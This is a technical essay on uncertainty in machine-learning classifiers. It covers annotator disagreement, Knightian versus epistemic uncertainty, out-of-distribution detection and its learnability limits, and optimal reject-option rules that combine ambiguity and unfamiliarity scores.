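To get label frequencies, researchers usually ask many people about one image instead of looking for many similar images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. They recruited 2,571 people online and asked each to sort 200 images, with an obvious picture every 20 trials to check their attention. After they dropped 14 people who did badly on these checks, the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, had 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

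People agreed about most of the images. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) used the answers to generate many plausible sets of label frequencies for each image, then checked how often the same label was the most common. For 178 of the 10,000 images (1.8%), the most common label changed in more than 1% of the sets. This measure detects near-ties, so it misses many ambiguous images. If 35 people call an animal a cat and 15 call it a dog, "cat" will be the most common label in more than 99% of the sets, even though 30% of the people disagreed.

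Street scenes produce more doubt. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, took 5,077 photographs of traffic in European cities, in which a labelling company had drawn 32,711 boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each box, they asked 20 online game players, who earned in-game currency for their answers, "Do you see a human being?" The most common answer was "yes" for 27,292 boxes, "no" for 2,646 and "can't solve" for 2,773, so for about one box in six it was not "yes". The "can't solve" option is useful because it lets people abstain, whereas the participants in CIFAR-10H had to pick one of the ten categories even if they had no idea.

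Even these datasets have fewer labels per input than the thousand in the example. By the same calculation as before, an even split among 50 people gives a 95% range of about 37% to 63%, and an even split among 20 people gives 30% to 70%. Medical datasets often have only three opinions per case. If two doctors say "cancer" and one says "no cancer", the range for "cancer" is 19% to 93%. If all three agree, the case may still be ambiguous, because three people choosing between two labels by tossing a coin would agree a quarter of the time.

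Many datasets do not include labels from several people for each input. ISIC 2019 contains about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that no public study gives several doctors' readings of each image. The paper therefore simulates nine dermatologists per image, using typical rates at which doctors confuse one condition with another. The simulation gave every image of a condition the same chance of confusion, so it could not show which images were hard.

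Developers sometimes discard the counts and train the classifier only on the label that won the majority vote, so an image with a vote of 26 to 25 looks as certain as one with 51 to 0. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes this happening with bone marrow samples, where a vote gives a borderline cell a definite label. Klugmann and colleagues measured the effect by training one network on the majority answers and another on the full counts, then comparing their predictions with people's answers about new boxes. The average distance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.25 for the network trained on majorities and 0.13 for the one trained on counts.

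The counts also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) again used CIFAR-10 images, but asked people for the probabilities of different labels instead of a single choice. The answers were similar to CIFAR-10H's for clear images but spread over more categories for some others. If only one click is allowed, everyone who is 70% sure of "cat" will click "cat", so the counts won't show their doubt.

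### When is a vote a probability?

In the cat and dog example, the labels came from owners, who knew the answer. In CIFAR-10H, they came from strangers looking at the same poor picture. If the strangers split evenly, it doesn't follow that half of all such pictures show cats. They might all show a breed of dog that many people mistake for a cat. Peterson and colleagues accept human answers as an estimate of the true label probabilities because they see no better source for images of this kind.

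For skin cancer there is a better source, since a pathologist can examine a tissue sample. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained neural networks on ISIC 2019 and found 823 images that all of them misclassified. If the errors had been unrelated to the images, all the networks would have misclassified about three images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly.

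The dermatologists disagreed more about the difficult images. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.275 for the difficult images and 0.456 for the others. They were also wrong more often. When there was a majority diagnosis, it matched the recorded label for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 14 difficult images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and the majority diagnosis was wrong every time. Anyone who treated the doctors' votes as probabilities would have badly underestimated the chance of that cancer.

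Tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels that Cino and colleagues could trace for the difficult images, which makes it less likely that the labels were wrong and the doctors right. Wrong labels were a particular concern because the researchers had selected images on which the networks disagreed with the labels. Because of this selection, we can infer little about ordinary images from the figures for difficult ones. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) also notes that tissue examination achieves only moderate agreement in dermatology.

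Each of these images has one true label, because the patient has a particular condition, but the photograph doesn't show which. This kind of ambiguous input fits Knight's idea of risk well, provided someone has found the true labels for enough similar images. If tissue samples from 1,000 patients with similar photographs show cancer in 500, a 50% chance of cancer is the same kind of probability as an insurer's chance of fire.

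Other inputs have **several labels that are true at once**. In "It started to rain. We went home.", one reader may label the second sentence as an effect of the first, another may label it as the next event in a sequence, and both are right. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studied how people label the relation between two pieces of text when no word such as "because" makes it explicit. It examined 300 labels, three for each of 100 items, and attributed 31% of them to inherent ambiguity. For one item, three people chose three different relations, and the paper describes at least one of the competing readings as justified alongside the others. Some other items were fragments of novels in which the surrounding story would have helped, so those are closer to the hidden-label case.

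When two labels are both true, a classifier that picks either one is right, so a 50–50 split between them does not mean a 50% chance of error. The split comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to one. If the classifier estimated the probability of each label separately, it could give both 100%. A test that accepts only one of the labels still creates some risk of error.

Finally, people may **disagree about what a category means**. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, discuss how to label people with bicycles in street scenes. Someone pushing a bike is a pedestrian, and someone riding one is a rider. Labelling guides commonly handle cyclists waiting at traffic lights by counting anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. In some photographs a car hides the feet, so the rule has a definite answer but nobody can tell what it is. In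 others the whole person is visible, but the guide does not cover the situation. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite guide could cover them all, and that a very long one would cause mistakes because people could not remember it.

Suppose 60% of annotators label a fully visible person as a pedestrian. With enough annotators, that share can be measured as precisely as any insurer's statistics. It gives the probability that the next annotator will say "pedestrian", so predicting the annotators' answers is a case of risk. But the 60% is not the probability of some hidden fact about the person in the photograph, and another company with a slightly different labeling guide might get 95%. Langlois and Cosgel defended a similar reading of Knight, in which uncertainty arises because people have not settled the categories.

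This kind of disagreement is probably common when labels express opinions. Developers train chatbots partly on datasets in which people say which of two answers they prefer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were pure mistakes.

In practice, annotators can disagree about one image for several reasons at once, such as a hidden fact, a vague category and a careless annotator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates what annotators believe the label should be from how reliably they express that belief. The model has terms for the item's difficulty, each annotator's habits and momentary lapses. To estimate these terms, researchers need to know who gave each answer, but many datasets record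 only totals. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that the causes interact, since people from different groups may read the same unclear sentence differently. A 10 to 10 split alone is therefore consistent with risk, two correct answers or a badly written labelling guide.

### What a second photograph can settle

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of observed features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when each case has a single measurement. With a second measurement, the same cases become points on a plane, and a line separates the two classes completely, so the aleatoric uncertainty disappears.

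The ambiguity in CIFAR-10H is partly due to its small images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. Peterson and colleagues welcomed the low resolution because people make few errors on sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects. Larger photographs of the same animals would probably settle many of the disputed cases. Schwirten and colleagues similarly describe a distant shape that might be a person, which nobody could identify from one image but which might become clear if a camera tracked it over time.

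Poor photographs are common in medicine too. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes 716 cases in which patients had photographed their own skin. All three dermatologists judged the images good enough to assess in only 318 of them. A sharper picture would sometimes be enough, but a doctor may need to see or touch the skin in person.

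So, as Young argues, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data someone can collect. More opinions about a blurred photograph will not show which animal is in it, but a sharper photograph may. Neither will settle whether a cyclist with one foot on the kerb counts as a pedestrian, though a clearer rule could. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) similarly notes that labelling guides can cause variation in labels that researchers often regard as irreducible because it is in the data.

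For anyone who has only the blurred photograph, the 50% chance of a cat is a statistical probability, and so a case of risk, even if a second photograph could remove the uncertainty. Otherwise coins and dice would not count as risk either. Someone who could measure exactly how a coin left the thumb might predict how it would land, but we still call the toss a case of risk for people who cannot. Similarly, insuring houses is a case of risk even though the insurer could learn more by inspecting the wiring of every house.

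*JUCAL* points out that useful extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but can increase it for some inputs. In its example, a property looks almost impossible to sell. If the seller then mentions that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the chance of a sale may rise to close to 50%, which makes the outcome much harder to predict.

Extra features also leave fewer examples of each kind of input. Suppose the owners of the 1,000 animals each supply a second photograph, and these fall into 500 recognisably different types with two animals in each. The second photographs contain useful information, but a classifier that treats each type separately now has only two labels per type, as in the middle row of the table. Unless it can generalise from one type to another, a well-measured risk has become Ellsberg ambiguity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a general trade-off in which more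 features reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. Insurers who split houses into finer groups likewise have fewer fires to count in each.

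## Is an input unlike the training data a case of Knightian uncertainty?

When an input is unlike anything in its training data, a classifier has no similar examples, much as Knight's manufacturer had no similar factory extensions to count. But inputs can be unfamiliar for different reasons, and only some of those reasons involve a possibility missing from the list of labels.

### Three sorts of unfamiliar input

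Suppose developers train a classifier on daytime photographs of traffic, with the labels "car", "lorry" and "pedestrian". A photograph of a car at night shows **a known class in new conditions**. A daytime photograph of a bicycle shows **a missing class**, because none of the labels fits it. A black image taken with the lens cap on is **an invalid input**, because it contains nothing to label.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls a change in conditions "covariate shift" and a change in the classes "semantic shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives night-time driving as an example of the first and an unknown bicycle as an example of the second, and argues that each kind of shift needs its own detector. The classifier may still be right at night, though less often, but it can't be right about the bicycle because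 it has no class for it.

Whether an input is invalid or belongs to a missing class depends on the task. A handwritten letter of the alphabet is invalid for a machine that reads American ZIP codes, which contain only digits. British postcodes also contain letters, so a machine that reads them is missing 26 classes if its class list has only digits.

| Input | Is the correct label on the list? | Closest condition in decision theory |
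|---|---|---|
| Car at night | Yes | Ellsberg ambiguity or model misspecification |
| Bicycle | No | Unawareness |
| Black rectangle | There is no correct label | None |

For the car at night, the list is complete but the probabilities are in doubt. Two networks might label daytime photographs equally well, one mainly by outline and the other mainly by colour, but disagree after dark. If the developers are sure that one of them still works but do not know which, they face model ambiguity, as with Ellsberg's urn. If both might fail, they face misspecification. The developers cannot tell from daytime photographs which situation they are in.

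An input can be unlike a classifier's training data even when the developers have good statistics on how the classifier performs on such inputs. For example, researchers measured how often a sleep-stage classifier trained on adults was right about children. Once they had that figure, a child's recording became something like a case of risk rather than Knightian uncertainty, though it was still as unlike the training data as before.

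The bicycle is an unknown unknown about labels, like 00 for the roulette player who had never heard of it. But a classifier is not aware or unaware of things in the way a person is, so we have to consider what the people who chose its labels knew. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes in its best-known version. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) compares this with the more than 100,000 in WordNet, a database of English words. The people who chose ImageNet's 1,000 classes knew they were leaving things out, whereas the developers of a chest X-ray classifier in 2018 could not have known about COVID-19.

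The question of which label is correct doesn't apply to the black rectangle, so there are no label probabilities to be ignorant of. Developers can add a "no usable image" entry fairly easily because they know what should follow, such as a request for another picture. A "some other vehicle" entry is less useful because a bicycle and a tank call for different responses.

### Are epistemic and Knightian uncertainty the same thing?

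Machine-learning researchers usually classify uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as epistemic, and some equate epistemic uncertainty with Knightian uncertainty. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) uses "epistemic uncertainty", "Knightian uncertainty" and "unknown unknowns" as three names for uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

Imprecise probability allows a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. The argument for ranges is that a single distribution represents ignorance badly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that someone who knows less can add more candidates to a set of possible answers, but it is much less clear how to weaken a distribution, because its probabilities must always add up to one. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that Bayesian averaging over models hides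 how much their predictions differ.

Ranges capture what troubled people about Ellsberg's urn. In the cat and dog example, the range for the share of cats was narrow with 1,000 labels and wide with two. We can treat the ends of each range as the lower and upper probability of "cat". The distance between them shows how much is unknown, which we can't tell from the 50% in the middle.

But this mathematics cannot represent an unknown unknown. In the definition that Chau and colleagues use, the full set of outcomes has a value of exactly 1. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the lower probability of "cat or dog" is 100% however wide the range for "cat" is, and every distribution in the range is wrong if the animal is a fox. Adding the label "other" with a range from 0% to 100% is a reasonable precaution, but it turns an unlisted possibility into a listed one with an unknown probability,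 which is again Ellsberg ambiguity.

Epistemic uncertainty is not always Knightian either, even in the broad sense of uncertainty that nobody can measure as a probability. In Young's toy case, the doubt about type B inputs is epistemic because seeing one labelled type B input would remove all doubt about the others. But if the hidden coin was fair, each label has a probability of exactly one half, which Knight would have called risk.

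In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They use "Knightian uncertainty" only for unknown unknowns, and argue that machine learning largely overlooks it. The standard assumption that later inputs come from the training distribution rules out such surprises. They argue that Bayesian methods do not help, because a researcher has to define the space of possible hypotheses before calculating how uncertain to be about them.

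They make a similar point about meta-learning, in which developers train a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. The developers still have to specify the range of tasks. The system may cope with any task in that range, but there is no reason to expect it to cope with a kind of task the developers did not foresee.

Lehman and colleagues also see no theoretical reason to expect a network to give sensible probabilities for inputs far from its training data. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then finds a new variety that combines features of edible ones. The agent's network may well classify it as edible, but they think the rational choice is not to eat it.

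That seems right, but the mushroom is either edible or deadly, and both labels are on the list, so it is not an unknown unknown about labels. Probabilities can also justify refusing to eat it. If a meal is worth 1 unit and death is a loss of 1,000, anyone who puts the chance of death above 1 in 1,001 should refuse. But the network might put that chance at one in a million with no relevant examples to support the figure. This resembles the position of Knight's manufacturer, so the example supports Lehman and colleagues' worry about machine learning better than it supports their definition of Knightian uncertainty.

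Lehman and colleagues' point about Bayesian methods also needs a qualification, because a researcher has to define the hypotheses but does not have to name every label. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Dirichlet process, a standard statistical model with an unlimited supply of labels. After *n* observations, the chance that the next one has a new label is θ/(θ + *n*), where θ (theta) controls how often new labels appear. If θ is 100, the chance is 50% after 100 observations and 10% after 900. Someone who uses this model expects labels that nobody has thought of. But the model also assumes that new labels arrive at a smoothly declining rate, so it would be wrong if dozens turned up at once because somebody had moved the camera to another continent. Lehman and colleagues could fairly say that they had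 this kind of surprise in mind.

Part of the dispute is over what "Knightian uncertainty" means. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), which studies how to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues use the term for known events whose probabilities are unknown, and say that unimagined events go beyond it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) uses it for uncertainty about how far to trust one's own prior beliefs, and its examples include events with no historical parallel and opponents of an unknown kind. It lists a separate type for epistemic uncertainty that more information could reduce.

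In the broad sense, both the car at night and the bicycle can be cases of Knightian uncertainty, provided that nobody has statistics that apply to them. This condition can exclude some novel inputs, because people can sometimes collect statistics on novelty itself.

### Estimating the chance of something new

In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next observation belongs to a category not yet observed.

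Suppose a wildlife camera has taken 1,000 photographs and biologists have identified the animal in each. Twelve species appear in exactly one photograph each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is the share of photographs whose species appears only once, which is 12/1,000, or about 1.2%.

To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 1,000 photographs at random and treat it as the newest. It has a 1.2% chance of showing a species that doesn't appear in the other 999, because 12 of the photographs are the only ones of their species. The next photograph should have about the same chance of showing a new species if it comes from the same source.

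Biologists can also use the number of species that appear exactly twice to estimate how fast the chance of seeing a new one is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which applies these ideas to systems that generate text and other output, derives this estimate as twice the number of categories seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of observations. With 10 such species, the chance falls by 20/1,000,000 per photograph, so another 100 photographs should reduce it from 1.2% to about 1.0%. This would help biologists decide whether to leave the camera running.

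The chance of meeting an unlisted species is therefore a statistical probability. The biologists can't name the species, but they can plan for about 12 such photographs in the next 1,000, or somewhat fewer as the list grows. So the frequency of unknown unknowns can be a case of risk.

However, they cannot tell from the estimate which new species to expect. It might be a harmless vole or a wolf that threatens local sheep, so they cannot work out the expected loss from being wrong. The same difficulty arises in decision theory when someone adds "something else" to a list of states.

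The 1.2% is also an average over all photographs. A supervisor has to decide about one photograph at a time, and the average does not show which ones contain something new. Xie and colleagues deal with part of this problem. They start from conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. The usual versions choose only from labels that have already appeared, so their sets miss the correct label whenever it is new. In the Dirichlet example with θ = 100 and 100 observations, half of the next labels are new, so the sets can contain the correct label at most 50% of the time, whatever target is set.

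Xie and colleagues therefore add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they fit a model to inputs whose labels have appeared at least twice and use it to score how ordinary any input looks. They then compare the new input's score with the scores of inputs whose labels appeared only once. If a new photograph looks more ordinary than those of all 12 species seen only once, that is evidence against a new species, and the method may leave the joker out. The features limit how well this works, since a new species of deer may look just like a familiar one. Including the joker signals that the species may be new, but does not identify it.

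A more serious limitation is the assumption that the new observation comes from the same source as the old ones. The observations must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Xie and colleagues stress that they are not trying to detect outliers from another distribution. If the camera moves from a forest to a desert, the 1.2% no longer applies.

The usual training sets for image classifiers fail this condition in another way. ImageNet's creators chose the classes first and then gathered hundreds of photographs of each. No class appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new class is zero. This zero results from how they built the collection, and it would be absurd to use it to forecast what a camera will see in the street.

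A count of species also doesn't account for new conditions. The first heavy snow may make hundreds of photographs hard to classify without adding any species. The biologists could count weather conditions instead, but they would have to decide when two conditions are different.

### Making room for "none of these"

Developers can also try to collect novel inputs in advance, such as pictures of furniture for an animal classifier, and train the classifier to treat them differently from images that belong to its classes.

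One method is to add a "garbage" class and label all the extra images with it. Another keeps the list of labels unchanged and trains the classifier to give every label the same probability on an extra image, so with ten labels each should get 10%. For a photograph of a cat, the target is still 100% for "cat" and 0% for everything else. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) made this approach well known. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the quantity to minimise in training as the ordinary error on familiar examples plus a weight λ times the error on the extra images.

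An even spread of probabilities can hide the reason for doubt. With only two labels, "cat" and "dog", the target for a picture of a sofa is 50% each, which is also the correct output for the blurred photograph with 500 cats and 500 dogs among its near copies. A supervisor that uses only these probabilities could not tell the sofa from the ambiguous animal. A garbage class avoids this confusion.

Training on sample outliers turns some unknowns into known ones, and researchers call the extra images "known unknowns". More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that, in experiments on both images and text, this training also made classifiers better at recognising novelties that nobody had collected.

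Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They divided ImageNet classes into known classes, "negative" classes that supplied sample outliers for training, and unknown classes that appeared only in the final test. In one version, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown classes had little to do with dogs. Other versions were harder because the known and unknown classes were more alike. Most of the methods worked well on new photographs from the negative classes but tended to do poorly on photographs from the unknown classes, especially in the harder versions.

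These findings are compatible. Bisgin and colleagues note that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs usually work when the unknown classes are far from the known ones and typically fail when the two are similar. A dog-breed classifier trained to reject pictures of sofas may also learn to reject tables, but that training is unlikely to help it reject a breed missing from its list. Sample outliers therefore seem well worth having, but success on them is weak evidence about how a classifier will handle other unfamiliar inputs.

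Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for catastrophes. Their model divides possible events into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Teams would write detailed scenarios for events that nobody had imagined before, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each. This method, too, misses any event that nobody thinks of.

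*Belief functions* can acknowledge that a list of labels is incomplete without any examples of what is missing. A belief function distributes one unit of "mass", as a probability distribution does, but it can place mass on sets of labels as well as on single ones. Mass on {cat, dog} means that the animal is one or the other, without specifying which. The closed-world version assumes that the correct label is on the list, so the empty set must have a mass of zero. The open-world version drops this requirement, as *An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic* (2011) explains. Philippe Smets built the open-world version into his "transferable belief model", and *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (2013) describes mass on the empty set as "missing mass".

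Such mass can come from conflicting evidence. Suppose one detector puts 0.8 on {cat} and 0.2 on {cat, dog}, while another puts 0.6 on {dog} and 0.4 on {cat, dog}. To combine them, we multiply each mass from one detector by each mass from the other, and assign each product to the set of labels the two sets share. {cat} and {dog} share no label, so 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 goes to the empty set. {cat} receives 0.32, {dog} 0.12 and {cat, dog} 0.08. On the open-world reading, the 0.48 is a sign that the animal may be neither a cat nor a dog.

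*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) rejects this reading. It treats mass on the empty set as a sign that the sources were inconsistent, and redistributes it among the remaining labels. This is a good objection, because the detectors might conflict over an ordinary cat if one of them has a dirty lens. But two detectors trained on the same photographs may also both classify a fox as a cat, in which case they don't conflict and the empty set receives no mass. Conflict is a clue that the list of labels may be incomplete, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

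Not all newer systems based on belief functions use the open-world version. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains neural networks to predict belief functions over sets of classes, but excludes the empty set. Manchingal tests a network whose ten classes are animals and vehicles on pictures of house numbers. The network can spread its mass widely, which may serve as a warning, but even its most uncertain output means that the picture belongs to one of the ten classes.

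### When is it possible to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs?

A garbage class, a joker and mass on the empty set each let a classifier reject an input, but none guarantees that it will reject the right ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions any algorithm could learn to reject the right inputs from familiar examples alone.

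In this set-up, the training data contain only familiar inputs. Later inputs are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in an unknown proportion, and all the unfamiliar ones share a single extra label. The algorithm succeeds if, as the training data grow, its average error approaches the lowest its type of model could achieve. It must meet this standard for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that might occur, since nobody knows in advance which one will.

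They proved that no algorithm can succeed if any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs might occur. The main reason is that the two kinds of input can overlap. In an extreme case, they look exactly the same. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best policy is then to accept everything, and if 90% are unfamiliar, it is to reject everything. Either policy gives an error rate of 10%. But the training data are the same in both cases, so any algorithm must follow the same policy in both. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 90% in the second case, and choosing at random gives 50% in both.

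Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that learning to rank inputs by familiarity, without deciding which are unfamiliar, is also impossible in general. Researchers often judge detectors only on this ranking. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. To see why ranking can fail, suppose familiar inputs come in two equally common types, A and B. If all the unfamiliar inputs look like A, the best detector ranks B above A and scores 75%. If they all look like B, the same detector scores only 25%. Again, familiar examples cannot show which case holds.

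Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for familiar and unfamiliar inputs that never overlap, so the problem is not only that some inputs look identical. This result applies to types of model with limited flexibility, which include ordinary neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that more flexible models would not solve the problem, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier paper. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the next input to fall into one might be a familiar input that the sample happened to miss or an unfamiliar one. The examples are consistent with both possibilities.

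Learning becomes possible if something is known about the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each input is a single measurement, familiar inputs lie between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar ones are always more than 1 unit away from any familiar input. The detector can accept everything within 1 unit of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept almost every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this works whenever there is a known minimum gap. They also found that learning is possible without a gap if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the density of either varies smoothly enough.

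Fang and colleagues found another favourable case for neural networks, in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures. But a detector could then succeed just by accepting the pictures in its training data and rejecting all others, if that data included nearly every digit anyone would ever write. No one will ever have that much data, so the guarantee means little in practice.

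The minimum gap is a more useful condition, but developers have to know how large it is. They can measure the distances between familiar inputs, but their data don't include the distance to a novelty that has not yet appeared. They might make an estimate, in Knight's sense, by studying past novelties, such as the vehicles introduced over the last 20 years, and assuming that future ones will differ as much.

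These theorems concern guarantees, and methods without a guarantee can still work well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the standard tests have convenient properties, such as a wide gap. This is plausible at least for the tests. Bisgin and colleagues complain that the known and unknown classes in many of them are easy to tell apart, and that some researchers have even used random noise as the unknown class. A bicycle resembles a motorbike much more than random noise does, so a detector that does well on such tests may still miss the bicycle.

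## When does a supervisor need to know which kind of doubt it faces?

If a supervisor can only use the classifier's answer or abstain, the better option is the one with the lower average loss. The supervisor can compare the two losses without deciding whether the input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

### Chow's rule

The simplest case has no unfamiliar inputs. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of C, the supervisor should abstain when the chance of error is greater than C. This is Chow's rule, the rule for ambiguity rejection described earlier. For the squiggle that is a 4 six times in ten, the chance of error is 0.4, so the supervisor should abstain if C is 0.2 and answer if C is 0.5.

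No other rule can do better, because the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual inputs, and Chow's rule picks the option with the lower penalty for each one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow's 1970 paper with this strategy and with an analysis of the trade-off between errors and abstentions. Schuster points out that C also has an upper limit. With two labels, even a random guess is right half the time, so a system should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than 0.5.

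Some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose missing a cancer carries a loss of 1, a false alarm carries a loss of 0.2, and a patient has a 10% chance of cancer. Answering "no cancer" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and answering "cancer" has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. "No cancer" is the better answer, so 0.1 is the figure to compare with C. Statisticians call the expected loss of an answer its conditional risk, written *r*(*x*) for an input *x*. When every mistake carries a loss of 1, the conditional risk is the chance of error.

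*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. If a classifier tends to overstate the probability of "no cancer", for example, the supervisor can require a higher probability before accepting that answer. Developers can set such thresholds if they can measure the errors on familiar inputs. The thresholds help little with an unfamiliar input, for which the classifier may be almost certain without good reason.

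### Adding the two doubts together

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule when some inputs are unfamiliar. It uses six quantities:

- *r*(*x*) is the conditional risk of the classifier's answer, supposing that *x* is familiar.
- *e*₁ is the cost of abstaining on a familiar input.
- *e*₂ is the cost of answering on an unfamiliar input.
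- *e*₃ is the cost of abstaining on an unfamiliar input, which must be less than *e*₂.
- π is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar.
- *g*(*x*) is *p*_O(*x*)/*p*_I(*x*), where *p*_O(*x*) is how often unfamiliar inputs look like *x* and *p*_I(*x*) is how often familiar inputs do.

Of all the inputs the system receives, a share (1 − π) · *p*_I(*x*) are familiar and look like *x*, and a share π · *p*_O(*x*) are unfamiliar and look like *x*. Multiplying each share by the relevant cost gives the contribution of such inputs to the total:

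Answering: (1 − π) · *p*_I(*x*) · *r*(*x*) + π · *p*_O(*x*) · *e*₂

Abstaining: (1 − π) · *p*_I(*x*) · *e*₁ + π · *p*_O(*x*) · *e*₃

The supervisor should use the answer when answering costs less. If we subtract π · *p*_O(*x*) · *e*₃ from both sides and divide by (1 − π) · *p*_I(*x*), this condition becomes

*r*(*x*) + (*e*₂ − *e*₃) · π/(1 − π) · *g*(*x*) < *e*₁

If no inputs are unfamiliar, π is 0, the second term vanishes, and we are back to Chow's rule with C = *e*₁.

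Suppose *e*₁ is 0.2, *e*₂ is 1, *e*₃ is 0, and one input in 20 is unfamiliar, so π is 0.05. Then π/(1 − π) is 1/19, and the supervisor should use the answer when *r*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)/19 is below 0.2.

| Input | *r*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) | *g*(*x*)/19 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Answer |
| Ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | Abstain |
| Unfamiliar | 0.02 | 20 | 1.053 | 1.073 | Abstain |
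| Slightly doubtful on both counts | 0.12 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.225 | Abstain |

The supervisor needs both scores, but only their weighted sum affects the decision. For the input in the last row, neither kind of doubt reaches 0.2, so a supervisor that checked ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately, each against a limit of 0.2, would wrongly accept the answer.

The supervisor can also be right to abstain without knowing what kind of input it has. In the "unfamiliar" row, *x* is 20 times as typical of unfamiliar inputs as of familiar ones. But unfamiliar inputs are rare, so the chance that this one is unfamiliar is only about 51%. Abstaining still has a much lower expected loss than answering.

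Developers who struggle to put all these costs on one scale can instead require the supervisor to accept, say, at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones, and then look for the rule with the fewest errors among the familiar inputs it accepts. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule still compares a weighted sum of *r*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) with a threshold. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proved the same for another version of the problem and concluded that methods based on a single score are not optimal. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also derived an optimal rule for rejecting both hard and unfamiliar inputs, and its practical methods combine two scores.

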